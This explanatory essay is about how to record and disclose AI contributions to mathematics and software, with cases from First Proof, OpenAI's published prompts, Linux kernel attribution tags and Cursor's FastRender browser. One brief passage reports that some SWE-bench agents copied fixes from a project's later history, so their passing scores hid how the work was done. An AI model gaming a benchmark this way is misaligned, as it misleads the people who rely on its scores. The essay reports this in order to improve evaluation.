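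The stages are the most informative of the short forms, mainly because they record the origin of an argument separately from its checking. If a mathematician verifies an AI's lemma line by line, the lemma is still the AI's. Tian and Narayanan also reject percentage splits, because the result depends on whether one counts time, text, steps or originality. In Schmitt's paper, for example, Claude and GPT-5.2 formalized part of a second proof in Lean, and Schmitt didn't edit any of the code. The AI share is 100% by lines of code, but Schmitt decided what to formalize and wrote the geometric half of that proof himself. The second proof would therefore get a C on the Aletheia scale while the first gets an A, so a single grade for the whole paper would be wrong for one of them.

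Marking AI text is simple and honest, but it shows only who wrote the words, so an author who rewrites a machine's idea in their own prose can mark the paragraph as human. GAIDeT has a similar weakness because its sample declaration uses a fixed phrase, stating that the AI worked "under full human oversight". That phrase would suit the editing of Schmitt's paper much better than the benchmark runs, where the models worked without human intervention. It may still be adequate for the many papers in which AI only corrected the English.

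The significance rating guards against exaggeration, including by mathematicians. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* notes that they have an incentive to overstate the AI's share of their work, because it brings publicity. The paper's 2026 ratings already look dated in one respect. The authors knew of no autonomous result close to level 3, the standard of the top five journals, but in May the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended OpenAI's unit-distance paper to one of those journals without hesitation if a human had written it.

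### Rewriting "our AI proved the theorem"

A company could have announced Schmitt's result by saying "Our AI proved the theorem". Ordinary sentences can replace that claim without any codes:

Johannes Schmitt chose the question. Claude noticed the pattern in early computations, and Schmitt stated it as a conjecture. AI models then tried to prove it as part of a benchmark, with access to mathematical software and no hints from people. Several failed, but multiple runs of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro found the same argument. Schmitt selected one GPT-5 run to publish, and the printed proof is GPT-5's text apart from minor formatting. Claude helped to find a wrong formula in a remark accompanying the proof, and Schmitt's paper corrects it.

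Each sentence could turn out to be false. If a transcript showed that Schmitt suggested the key inequality, the claim about hints would be false, though the rest could still be true. The same transcript would not disprove "Our AI proved the theorem", since whoever wrote it could always reply that the AI had done most of the work.

The longer version also shows that the models were told that even splits give the largest value and only had to prove it. This is easier than also having to find the best splits, but readers would need the exact wording of the problem to judge how much easier. The vaguest words are "several" and "multiple". Schmitt does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

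### When choosing is the only help

Schmitt's choice of run made little difference to the mathematics because other runs had reached the same argument. Such choices matter far more when the AI continues from what a person chose.

Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. A single run succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. In four complete runs, the chance of at least one success is about 0.4%. Now suppose the model writes four versions of each step, and a mathematician picks a correct one, if there is one, before the model goes on. The probability that all four versions of a step are wrong is 1/16, so the whole proof succeeds with probability (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%. The model writes forty steps in both cases, and the mathematician contributes no ideas.

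The mathematician deserves some credit here because each choice determines what the model works on next. If the mathematician had chosen only at the end, it would be fair to give them none. Tian and Narayanan count selecting promising directions as part of interactive collaboration, which seems right. The Aletheia paper's level A rules out only "essential" human intervention, so authors could argue either way about whether such work qualifies.

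One test of the mathematician's contribution is whether a program could have made the same choices. If the mathematician only kept the steps that Lean accepted, a program could have done that, and the AI could have managed without the person. If the choices took mathematical judgement, the model and the mathematician achieved the 52% success rate together, and someone who uses the model alone should not expect to match it.

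It also matters to buyers whether people had to pick out the AI's correct answers afterwards. "Aletheia correctly answered 13 Erdős problems" is true, but mathematicians had to pick those 13 out of 212 answers. A customer without mathematicians would have had the same 212 answers and no way to tell which to trust.

An interaction card can hide the fact that people chose among several AI outputs. The card for a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo shows them asking a hard question and Aletheia replying with a proof outline and its crucial ideas. According to a footnote in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, other models received the same prompt, and the two mathematicians found only Aletheia's output useful. One more row on the card would have covered this. To add such a row, authors need to know how many outputs they looked at, who chose among them and why, which is hard to reconstruct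 once they have deleted the rejected outputs.

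## Keeping the record while the work is done

An author who starts documenting AI-assisted work only after it succeeds will usually still have the finished text and the last conversation, but may have lost the earlier attempts. Nobody knows in advance which session will produce the result, so it is safest to log every session from the start. Even a fact as simple as which AI tools were used can go unreported. The Ramanujan Challenge, a mathematics competition whose entrants used AI models and proof software, received 167 submissions answering its set questions, and 53 of them left this out, according to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026).

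### OpenAI's week on First Proof

In February 2026, anyone could enter the first batch of First Proof and had a week to attempt its ten problems. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the rules barred human mathematical input, but *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers did not enforce any rules about how people worked. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. The company's researchers prompted the model during the week without keeping clear records of the transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

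OpenAI's own account, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), came six days later and lists several kinds of human help. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people also picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called this "limited human supervision" and conceded that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

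This account is fairly candid, but it uses words like "sometimes" and "a few" where a log would have contained numbers. OpenAI thought five of the proofs were probably correct, but readers can't tell what kind of help each of the five had. They also can't tell which version of the model wrote each proof, because the model was still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said the model solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that.

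The missing detail matters most for problem 6. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes a prompt for it that begins "Try using a BSS barrier type argument", which names a known proof technique. A dated transcript would show whether OpenAI's staff were only sending the model back to its own idea from an earlier attempt, or whether a mathematician suggested the technique, in which case a person may have supplied the most important step.

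The quoted words may not be the original ones. OpenAI added an appendix of prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions", and Anthropic does not say whether its quotation comes from there. OpenAI also developed a way of prompting the model without human intervention, but The Stack reports that OpenAI had tried it on only one of the proofs. Rerunning a proof this way can show what the model can do alone, but not how much help it had the first time.

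Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians who set the problems, asked Howlett, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The organisers ran the second batch themselves, so it did not depend on what entrants remembered.

### What to log

The engineer who built the receipts program could have kept an adequate record with about seven habits:

1. Before the first prompt, write down the exact version of the model and the harness, and all the settings. Note any change when it happens. A product name is not enough, because companies sometimes update a model without renaming it.
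2. Save everything the model receives, including standing instructions and attached files. The harness often adds text that nobody typed, so the copy should come from the harness and not from the engineer's notes. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can fix real software faults and prove their fixes correct, records the agent's view as the agent saw it "rather than reconstructed afterwards".
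3. Log every tool call with its complete output, including warnings and errors. The log should go to disk as the work proceeds, since a crash can otherwise destroy it.
4. Date each intervention, and say who made it and why. For the receipts program, the entry would be "Saturday 16:30, noticed 3 April read as 4 March, told the model to put the day first".
5. Keep abandoned runs and rejected outputs, with a line on why each was dropped. The engineer's five failed starts belong here.
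6. At the end of each session, record the hours people spent, the computing time, the cost and the number of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. A monthly bill may combine several projects and be impossible to divide later.
7. Calculate a checksum for each file and store the list somewhere else. A checksum is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing a single letter of the file gives a different code.

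Software can do most of this automatically, but a person has to explain why they intervened or gave up on a run. The log should also show when no person was involved. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can choose its own problem and write the program that judges the answers. A person normally has to approve this program, but in autonomous mode the system approves it and records that the approval was automatic and which checks it was based on. Without that entry, a reader could easily assume that "approved" meant a person had reviewed the program.

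### Prompts, sessions and labels in software

Programmers can record some of this information in the message that accompanies each commit. The internet company Cloudflare used Claude to write much of a library, released in 2025, for OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another. Its engineers put prompts in the commit messages, so anyone who opens one of those commits can read the request next to the resulting code. This method needs no special software, but someone has to copy the prompt across, and a commit message has no obvious place for the model's replies or for attempts that led to no commit.

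Publishing whole sessions fills that gap. *SWE-Proof* prints three in full, all by Claude Opus 4.8, each including the agent's view, a log ending with the submission, and the final code changes. In one session the agent wrote a formal specification that passed verification on the first attempt, but its patch did not fix the fault. Readers can see from the record how both results came about, which a table of scores could not show. The three sessions were chosen to illustrate different outcomes, so they are weak evidence of how often each occurs.

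The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, tried a much shorter record. From April 2026, its rules called for an "Assisted-by" tag in the commit message of any patch made with AI help, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reported. The tag at first named the tool and model. For example, Bommarito's patch *checkpatch: recognize Assisted-by: tag* (2026) has one tag for Claude Opus 4.6 and another for GPT-5.4 used through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

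In July Brauner's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM", short for large language model, on the grounds that naming products gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. The drawback was that readers could no longer tell an old model from a new one. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026), replying on the mailing list, suggested adding a few words such as "design, codegen, tests" to show what the AI had done. That seems more useful to a reviewer than a product name, and Ryabitsev found it easy to teach an agent to add them.

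Developers also disagreed about whether to have the tag at all. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended it in the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, saying it was already useful for many patches in his area. A participant in the same thread asked how much AI help should require the tag, since it would look the same on a patch generated from one prompt and on one that a developer had reviewed carefully.

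Maintainers later decided to drop the tag requirement. Only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the release then being prepared had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors had never heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could learn almost nothing from a missing tag. They made the decision at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) recounts, and by then Kroah-Hartman supported the change.

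By early November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer included the tag. It still allows only people to sign off a patch and makes them fully responsible for it. Maintainers are still interested in how patches are made. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that they want this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The Linux kernel's guidelines for tool-generated content (2026) suggest including the prompts if most of the code came from a short set of them, and a summary if the session was long.

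A cover letter has room for a full explanation, but it is not part of the commit history. LPAR objects that if serious defects appear later, nobody will easily know whether AI-generated code introduced them. A developer could still search the mailing list's archive, but that is slower than reading a tag.

Agent Trace, a draft format that the coding company Cursor published in January 2026, puts the information in a file that software can write and read. For each stretch of code, the file records the line numbers and whether a person, an AI or both wrote it, and can link to the conversation that produced it. Contributors don't have to remember anything, which avoids the kernel's main difficulty. But the format stores only a link, so the conversation is lost if a team deletes its old sessions. Later edits can also mix human and AI work within a line.

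### A ledger for research

A research record should include the question as well as the work, because a researcher can quietly change a claim to fit the result. Eigner and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent checks mathematical claims using Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. On 21 October 2026 they tried it on the claims that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n and that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37.

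Before running any of the programs, the agent copied both claims word for word into a *frozen claim list*. It also settled ambiguities by rules fixed in advance. The number 0.37 could be exact or rounded, and one reading might be true while the other was false, so the list included both readings. The largest value is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. An author who saw this answer could otherwise insist that the claim had always meant the rounded value. The author still has to choose a reading, but the list lets everyone see that the choice came after the result.

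The *event ledger* is a dated list of what happened during the run. Before each call to a program, the agent saved the code, calculated the file's checksum and noted the time. When the call ended, it noted the time again and saved the complete output beside the code. Failed calls stay in the record. For instance, MATLAB first returned "Unable to prove" for a direct query about n³ − n. The code then wrote n as 6k + r and checked each of the six possible remainders r. The record marks this proof as only a partial match to the claim, a limitation that a polished write-up would probably have left out. The match is partial because the reduction to six remainders appeared in a comment that MATLAB had not checked.

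Eigner and colleagues archived the input, the claim list, the code, the raw outputs, the ledger and the final report with a *checksum manifest*, a list of each file's checksum. A reader can recalculate the checksums to see whether a file has changed since the manifest was made. The manifest alone can't prove that the files existed on 21 October, since someone could alter a file and then update its entry. To prove the date, an author needs to leave a dated copy of the manifest with somebody else.

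One weakness is that the agent records the timestamps and manages the folder for its own run. A separate script checks that the times, order and checksums are consistent, but a consistent ledger can still omit something. It would be safer for the harness to write the ledger where the agent cannot edit it. The test was also very undemanding, with only two short claims and three programs that ran for only 91 seconds in total.

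### Where logs fail

Real projects run for much longer, and their logs soon become too large to read. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls overnight, reading them at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. Eigner and colleagues propose a short *dialog report* that counts the turns in which the person corrected the AI's course, or the AI corrected the person's, and quotes the person's words verbatim from the decisive ones. The report can reveal mistakes that no check of the output would find, such as an AI running experiments before anyone had agreed on their design. Whoever writes the report still decides what counts as a correction, so the method requires them to state their rule and give both totals for borderline cases. The team did not write a dialog report for the October run, so the example doesn't show how well the method works on a long log.

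Complete logs also capture secrets. If an agent opens a settings file to find out why a program will not start, any password in that file goes into the log. Transcripts can also contain customers' data or a colleague's unpublished idea. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) asked participants to record their screens while they worked, and let them mask private material before the researchers published the recordings. People who publish transcripts can do the same, provided they mark each cut and keep the original. If a password gets into a repository, its owner has to change it, because earlier commits still contain it even after someone deletes it from the current files.

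Work that moves between tools leaves a partial log in each. OpenAI's staff passed proofs between the internal model and ChatGPT, and a person moving text this way may shorten or correct it without either log showing the change. The simplest remedy is to save the text at each transfer and note where it came from. A screen recording covers every tool on the computer, though it is tedious to search. The formalization study also asked for images of any scratch paper, a sensible request because a mathematician may work out the decisive hint by hand and type only the last line.

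When part of the log is missing, people fill the gap from memory. OpenAI was right to label its appendix as a simulation, and other authors should also mark reconstructed prompts plainly. Asking a model to recall an old session is worse, because it can produce a plausible prompt even if nobody typed it. People's memories are selective too. If the engineer wrote up the receipts weekend on Monday morning, the account would probably include the correction to the dates but might easily omit the five abandoned runs.

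## Publishing prompts, harnesses and transcripts

An author who has kept a full record still has to decide how much of it to publish. The prompt is usually the shortest part, while a transcript can run to hundreds of pages. OpenAI made different choices for two mathematical results in 2026. In May it released its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture with an edited version of the model's reasoning. In July it released its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture with the prompt that led to it.

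### The cycle double cover prompt

The cycle double cover conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces. The general question had been open for about fifty years.

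OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long. It first reduces the problem to graphs with three edges at every point. It then uses an earlier theorem to label each edge with a string of three bits, not all zero, so that the labels at each point add up to zero (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0). The new step replaces each label with a pair of strings, so that any string appears on two of the edges at a point or on none. The edges that share a string form cycles, and since each edge has two strings, the cycles cover each edge exactly twice. OpenAI credits the proof entirely to its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and used Codex for the write-up.

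None of this argument is in OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. The prompt gives exact definitions, tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists, and rules out partial results. Most of its two pages explain how to manage up to 64 AI agents at once:

- The agents should start from very different approaches. The main agent should not tell most of them which approach it favours, so that they don't all settle on the same attractive but incomplete idea.
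- The main agent should keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and move agents away from crowded ones. If an approach gets stuck on a lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, the main agent should drop it until an agent proposes something new.
- Adversarial agents should check every candidate proof for particular mistakes, such as using an edge the wrong number of times or assuming a statement equivalent to the conjecture.
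- The model should search the web only for ordinary background, and should spend at least eight hours on the problem before returning or giving up.

The prompt lets a reader judge how much mathematics people supplied. It includes "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints" in a long list of possible approaches, and the proof uses both. This is a weak hint, because the theorem about labels is a result about flows and was already decades old. The instruction to assume that the conjecture was true probably helped more, because the model didn't need to spend time looking for a counterexample.

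However, a reader can't tell from a prompt alone whether the model followed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour, though the prompt asked for eight. The model may have added up the time of all 64 agents, or it may have ignored the request. The prompt also doesn't show whether the adversarial agents caught any mistakes or whether the model kept to the limits on web searches.

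### What the harness adds

Boldt praises OpenAI for publishing this prompt but objects that it did not reveal the model version. He seems to have missed that the document containing the prompt names GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in its first lines.

The harness is a more serious omission. The prompt includes an instruction to use "multiagent v2", which is presumably the software that starts the agents and passes messages between them, but OpenAI does not describe it in either document. Someone who pasted the same two pages into an ordinary chat window would not be repeating the experiment.

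If an author publishes the harness as well as the prompt, readers can see what text the harness adds to the prompt, which tools the model has and what makes it stop. First Proof's organisers published both the prompts and the harnesses for its second batch, so anyone with access to the same models can repeat the test.

A prompt and a harness describe a procedure, but not how many times it was run. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it made for the cycle double cover proof. The prompt forbids the model to search for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which suggests that OpenAI had used similar wording on other problems. If so, readers would want to know how many of those problems the model failed to solve.

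### Reasoning traces and summaries

The finished unit-distance proof gives little idea of why a question about points in the plane should lead to algebraic number theory, but the model's reasoning helps explain it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from that reasoning suggesting that the best arrangements of points might involve extremely complicated algebraic numbers, and that this could be a source of counterexamples. The passage continues, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The disproof depends on number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions.

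The reasoning also partly explains why the model built up its number fields in steps of degree three, although steps of degree two are slightly simpler to write down. Alon and his eight co-authors could not see why from the proof, but they found a line in the reasoning about "nuisances" that affect steps of degree two and disappear with degree three. This would be useful to someone adapting the method, because it suggests that the choice was a matter of convenience.

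These passages came from an edited text. OpenAI (2026) called it an "abridged version" of the model's chain of thought (reasoning trace), and Smithsonian Magazine called it a "rewritten summary". The model had written hundreds of pages, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, and no outside expert had seen the original output.

Anyone who shortens hundreds of pages will tend to keep the ideas that worked, so a summary can show where the successful idea appeared but is poor evidence of how long the model spent on bad ones or whether it nearly gave up. An editor may even have changed the sentence about number fields. A full trace is better evidence on all these points, although it may not include everything that affected the model's answer.

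The proof that OpenAI published was also an edited version of the model's text. Alon and colleagues explain that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then worked with Codex to improve the exposition. Bloom, one of them, wrote that the original proof was completely valid but that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere had "significantly improved" it. With the original output, readers could see how much of the improvement was in the wording and how much in the mathematics.

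OpenAI probably also published the prompt, although Boldt writes that it did not. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that the successful prompt is in OpenAI's research paper, and the critical essay *Weaponized Miscommunication* lists the prompt among the things OpenAI released.

The essay instead describes people writing an instruction that produced the model's prompt, and objects that OpenAI did not publish that instruction. If an AI system wrote the prompt, readers need the earlier instruction to know what people contributed. Boldt says experts "undoubtedly" wrote the cycle double cover prompt, but a model could also have produced the prompt's list of common mistakes.

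### What transcripts reveal

A transcript shows what the model did as well as what people asked it to do. A transcript for the cycle double cover proof would show when each agent started, which web pages it opened and which candidate proofs the adversarial agents rejected. It would also show whether the decisive idea came from one agent or from combining the work of several.

Transcripts can also show that a score does not measure what people thought it did. SWE-bench is a coding test in which AI agents fix real faults in open-source programs. In 2025, people who read published logs from the test found that some agents had looked through the later history of a project, where the fix already existed. The automatic tests passed either way, so nobody could tell from the scores whether an agent had copied a fix or worked it out.

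Most readers will never open a log of this size, but it is still useful if a few determined ones search it for particular events, such as every command that opened an old version of a file, and report what they find.

A transcript matters even more for a long, one-off demonstration than for a benchmark, because a single undisclosed hint could account for the whole result, while one strange run among a benchmark's many tasks has little effect on the average. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose judging research-scale AI mathematics by its whole versioned workflow, including the target statement, model and tool configuration, intermediate work, resources, human interventions and review history.

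Jiang and colleagues also separate three things that people call reproducing a result: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, and independently reconstructing the argument. OpenAI released a Lean formalization of the cycle double cover proof, so readers can rebuild it. They can also reconstruct the three-page argument themselves. They can rerun the process only approximately, because they don't have a description of the harness.

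The essay on the unit-distance announcement calls for much less than a full transcript, only a short document that gives the instruction behind the prompt, the number of runs, and the procedure for choosing the problem and the output. This would be a sensible minimum for any one-off demonstration, as long as the author also lists what people did during the run. Readers would still need a transcript to check the author's account.

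### Should authors have to publish their prompts?

The Leiden Declaration asks authors to disclose their use of AI, look for earlier work that the AI failed to cite, and provide a formalization where feasible. Boldt thinks this is not enough. He wants anyone who reports AI-generated mathematics to publish the prompts and the exact versions of the model and harness. His main reason is that mathematicians should try to increase human understanding, including of how people and machines find results.

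The cycle double cover prompt supports his argument, since other mathematicians can try its techniques on their own problems. But a single successful run cannot show which of those techniques mattered. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributes the success to telling the AI not to give up, which is one of more than a dozen instructions in the prompt.

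#### Outputs vary between runs

One objection is that publishing a prompt is pointless because the same prompt can produce a proof one time and nonsense the next. Boldt answers, as in his comparison with chemistry, that others can repeat the run. How much they learn depends on the number of runs.

After checking the unit-distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. Even with the most computing, the internal model succeeded only about half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. A single failed rerun would therefore be weak evidence against OpenAI's claim. Five failures in a row would be stronger evidence, because a model that succeeds half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row.

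Suppose an author publishes a prompt without a success rate, and a reader runs it ten times. If three runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 7% to 65%. That range is wide, but it shows that the true rate is well above one in a thousand and that the method is far from reliable. If all ten runs fail, a true rate of 50% is very unlikely, but 10% is still quite possible, since a prompt with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

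Repeated runs can also show which parts of a prompt matter. A researcher could run the full prompt twenty times, then twenty times without the instruction to keep going. If the full prompt succeeded twelve times and the shorter one four times, the instruction probably helped. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the instruction made no difference.

Anyone who tries this with the cycle double cover prompt should use the original model, or another whose training ended before July 2026, because a model trained later may have learned the published proof.

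#### Prompts can be valuable

A company may also want to keep its prompts secret because it spent months learning how to write them. Boldt doesn't discuss this objection, and OpenAI's behaviour suggests it is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI timed the cycle double cover proof to coincide with the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Scientific American reported, so the published prompt also worked as an advertisement.

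The objection is stronger for harnesses and full reasoning traces. A small company's harness may be its only product, and competitors could train their own models on a detailed trace. Such a company can reasonably keep both private, but readers then have less evidence about what its AI did alone.

#### The model may be unavailable

Quanta Magazine noted that the model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture was not available to the public. Outsiders therefore could not rerun the prompt on it, no matter how carefully OpenAI documented the settings.

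They could still check the prompt for hints and try the problem on other models. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 also disproved the conjecture when given a small hint. This makes OpenAI's claim more plausible but does not confirm it. Ma already knew the conjecture was false, which made it much easier to choose a helpful hint.

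#### The demand may be unfair

Mathematicians who work without AI don't have to publish their notebooks. Boldt defends the stricter rule for AI users by arguing that they do less of the work and that the rule would protect referees from a flood of quickly generated, low-quality papers.

This seems to be his weakest argument. Attaching a prompt takes about a minute, so the requirement would hardly discourage someone who submits a new AI-generated paper every week. His demand for a machine-checked formalization would be a better filter, because bad proofs would fail the check.

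The case for requiring researchers to publish their prompts is much stronger when a paper makes a claim about what an AI can do, because the prompt is then part of the evidence, as the dose is in a drug trial. If AI only tidied the English or found a reference, publishing every prompt would be a burden with little benefit.

### "Just post the prompt"

Similarly, readers who are tired of AI-written essays ask authors to post the prompt instead. If everything the author had to say was already in the prompt, the AI added only length, and readers could give the prompt to their own AI and ask for a version that suits them.

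This is good advice for a two-page essay that grew out of three sentences, but it would make no sense for a mathematical proof, where the AI's contribution is the reason for publishing. A reader given only the cycle double cover prompt would have to pay for up to 64 agents and might still not get a proof. For work like this, authors should publish the prompt along with the result.

Even for essays, the opening prompt is a poor substitute for the full transcript if the work took many exchanges. Suppose an author asks for an essay on rent control, rejects the first outline, supplies a study that the AI missed and corrects two figures. The first prompt contains none of this, so publishing it alone would make the AI seem more capable than it was. The opening prompt for the receipts program also lacks the correction about dates that the engineer typed on Saturday.

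Writing one tidy prompt afterwards that includes every correction would mislead readers in a different way, because it would suggest that the author knew from the start what to ask for and that the AI needed only one attempt. The prompts simulating the original exchanges in OpenAI's appendix to its First Proof attempts have this weakness, though OpenAI labelled the appendix clearly.

Some authors can't post the original prompt because they no longer have it. Some tools expand a short request into a longer specification before the work starts, and may keep only the specification. An author who posts the specification as "my prompt" is publishing text an AI wrote. It would be more accurate to publish every surviving message in order, mark who or what wrote each one, and note where messages are missing.

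## Publishing the repository and its history

When a company publishes its repository, anyone can download the project and try to run it. Outsiders then have a good chance of catching an exaggeration, as they did with Cursor in January 2026.

### A browser "from scratch"

On 14 January, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described a harness that ran hundreds of AI agents on one project. Lin, an engineer at Cursor, had tested it by asking the agents to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor published the repository, FastRender, on GitHub.

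Lin concluded that hundreds of agents could make "real progress on ambitious projects", but never stated that the browser worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further on social media. He wrote that the browser "kind of works" after a week without human intervention, and his announcement drew over 6 million views, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. The headline of Goldman's *Fortune* article included the words "with no human help".

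Truell also said the browser's rendering engine, which turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, was "from-scratch in Rust", a programming language. He said its parts included a parser for HTML, the language of web pages, and a custom virtual machine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive.

### What outsiders found

On 16 January, the blogger embedding-shapes reported that FastRender's Rust code failed to compile, with 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The blogger then checked the last 100 commits, found none that compiled cleanly, and published the results. GitHub's automatic tests were also failing. Lin's post had no build instructions and did not identify the commit used for its screenshots.

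On the forum Hacker News, nindalf compared Truell's description with the project's dependencies, the outside packages it relies on. They included html5ever and cssparser, which nindalf traced to Servo, an existing browser engine in Rust, and rquickjs, which lets Rust programs use QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. In nindalf's view, FastRender was just Servo "with extra steps". Another commenter replied that people were reading the list without checking how the project used the packages. The commenter said that Servo's code handled only a few jobs, such as splitting HTML into its basic units, that a package called Taffy handled two kinds of page layout, and that the agents had written the remaining layout code and much else.

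Lin, replying on the forum as wilsonzlin, said that the harness could occasionally leave the repository incomplete and that he had now merged a newer version that fixed the build. He rejected the claim that the agents had only glued packages together, but agreed that they could have written some of those parts themselves.

By 19 January the repository had build instructions. The programmer Simon Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window, as he recounts in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* (2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, though one quotation mark appeared several times. Four days later he published an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), in which Lin loaded Wikipedia and CNN. Both were usable but slow. An agent had disabled JavaScript because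 the engine for it was unfinished.

### Which criticisms survived

The complaint about the build was correct, and Lin conceded it. But embedding-shapes also suggested that FastRender had never compiled, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The blogger had tested only about 100 of the project's nearly 30,000 commits, all from the end. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour, at which 100 commits would cover six minutes.

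Lin also explains there why the code was so often broken. When his team required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole system as many agents rushed to fix the same mistake. The team therefore let agents commit small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. With hundreds of agents, some error could nearly always be awaiting repair, even if each one lasted only minutes. Lin concluded that such a project needs a separate "green" branch, a version that an agent tidies up before release. Much of the dispute would probably never have started if Cursor had linked to such a branch on 14 January.

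The claim that FastRender was merely a wrapper around Servo did not hold up. Willison pointed out that the obvious display errors were evidence against it, since a program using an existing engine would have displayed the pages properly. In the thread where wilsonzlin answered questions about the build, one of the harshest critics, a browser developer, called the project "a uniquely bad design" but accepted that the agents had neither copied an existing browser nor simply connected packages.

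"From scratch" was still wrong in its ordinary sense. Truell's list included HTML parsing, but the agents had used Servo's code for that. The custom JavaScript machine existed but wasn't ready, and was being developed in a copy of Lin's own earlier parser project. Meanwhile, one agent had added QuickJS so that it could keep working. Lin called the outside packages an oversight in the instructions, because nobody had told the agents which parts they had to write themselves.

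Criticism of the code's quality also holds up. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm sells the tool that produced the score, so it has an interest in finding bad code, but the browser developer had reached a similar view by reading the code. Cursor had never presented FastRender as a finished product.

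Whether the agents worked without human help depends on the period considered. Lin told Willison that people can stop a run once it has started but can't steer it, which supports Truell's claim about the week. But the research project lasted about three weeks, and Lin's team rewrote the instructions along the way.

### How to read a repository

The dispute suggests a procedure that a programmer could follow for most published projects, probably in an afternoon if the code builds easily.

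1. Build the commit that was current when the makers announced the result. A later version may work only because of later repairs. If the build fails, try commits spread over the whole history. Testing every 300th commit of FastRender would have taken the same hundred builds as embedding-shapes's search and covered the entire project.
2. List the dependencies, then look for existing code that isn't on the list. Developers can copy a package straight into their own files, as FastRender's agents did with Taffy. Check where the program uses each package, because some may do very little. Also search for places where the program starts other programs on the computer.
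3. Read the automatic test results over time, including the reason for each failure. Some of FastRender's test runs failed because of errors in the file that tells GitHub what to run, which is no evidence about the browser. A long series of passes can be misleading too, if someone deleted the tests that used to fail.
4. Look at the times, sizes and authors of the commits. One very large commit may contain code from elsewhere, and an unfamiliar author may be a person stepping in. The commits just before a broken program starts working deserve the most attention.
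5. Run the program on inputs that its makers did not choose. Willison's blog was a good test for this reason. Note which features are switched off, since a demonstration without JavaScript leaves out one of the hardest parts of a browser.

It also helps to count the lines of code at a named commit. Lin gave FastRender's size as over a million lines, Willison as about 1.6 million, Truell as more than 3 million, and a later retelling in R&D World as 1.3 million. The counts may come from different dates, or only some may include copied code, but readers can't tell without a commit to check them against.

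### Anthropic's C compiler

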